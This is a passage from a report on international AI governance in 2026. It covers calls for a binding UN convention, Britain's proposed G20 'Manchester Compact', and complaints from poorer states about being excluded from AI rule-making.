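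### Calls for something stronger

Some leaders still want a binding agreement. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that President Erdoğan of Türkiye told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that a common legal framework was "long overdue" and urged governments to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. Finland and Norway's appeal for independent testing of frontier models also asked governments to explore creating an international institution. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that included a call for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

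None of these calls is binding. A UN convention would bind only the states that ratified it, and the United States is very unlikely to ratify one while it rejects global governance of AI. Governments could go ahead without the United States, as they did with landmines. Such a treaty could regulate American models sold in the countries that joined, but it would not govern how American companies train them.

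Britain is trying a different route, through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that Britain would seek a single set of global principles and standards when it leads the group in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office called the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (30 November 2026). It is meant to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

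The G20 can't make binding law, so the compact would be another declaration unless governments also turned it into a treaty. Its advantage is that both frontier powers would take part. Human oversight may be the easiest part to agree on, since by China's account of the Shenzhen talks, both countries have already agreed to keep AI under human control. Disclosure and independent checks would be harder, because they would open each country's leading companies to outside scrutiny. If Britain delays its own law while it negotiates, the compact will also test the critics' claim that soft agreements can put off binding rules.

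### What poorer states say

In theory, poorer countries have the most to gain from a single forum, because they have fewer specialists to send to separate meetings. On 7 July 2026, the UN Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a long-running UN forum on the information society all met in Geneva. The G7 had met in France and Pax Silica in Washington the month before, and the Shanghai conference followed ten days later. Holding three meetings in one city saves on flights, but a government with two AI specialists still can't attend all three at once.

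The argument about cost comes mainly from scholars such as Cihon and colleagues. In the September 2026 UN speeches quoted by Jahangir and Hendrix, governments spoke more about exclusion. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that AI would affect every state and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have a stake in shaping the rules and pointed to its reserves of critical minerals. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, a major source of cobalt, backed the UN Dialogue and a proposed fund to build AI capacity. In the UN transcript *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, El Salvador's chair describes many member states as "eager to finally have a say".

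The complaint is well founded. In 2024, a UN advisory body looked at seven major AI initiatives outside the UN and found that only the G7 members took part in all of them, while more than a hundred states took part in none. Chesterman, the body's principal researcher, cites this as evidence that the most important texts have hardly been global. The Council of Europe's convention did little to change this. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate it, but of these only Uruguay was listed as a signatory on 23 October 2026. No African country was listed.

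These governments would still disagree if they had seats in a universal forum. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". A treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation could raise this fear, because the nuclear treaty lets five states keep weapons that the other members give up. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia", and India defended each nation's right to develop its own models and strategies. If Erdoğan's convention is ever negotiated, these governments would have the say they have asked for, and some would use it to argue for fewer limits on AI.
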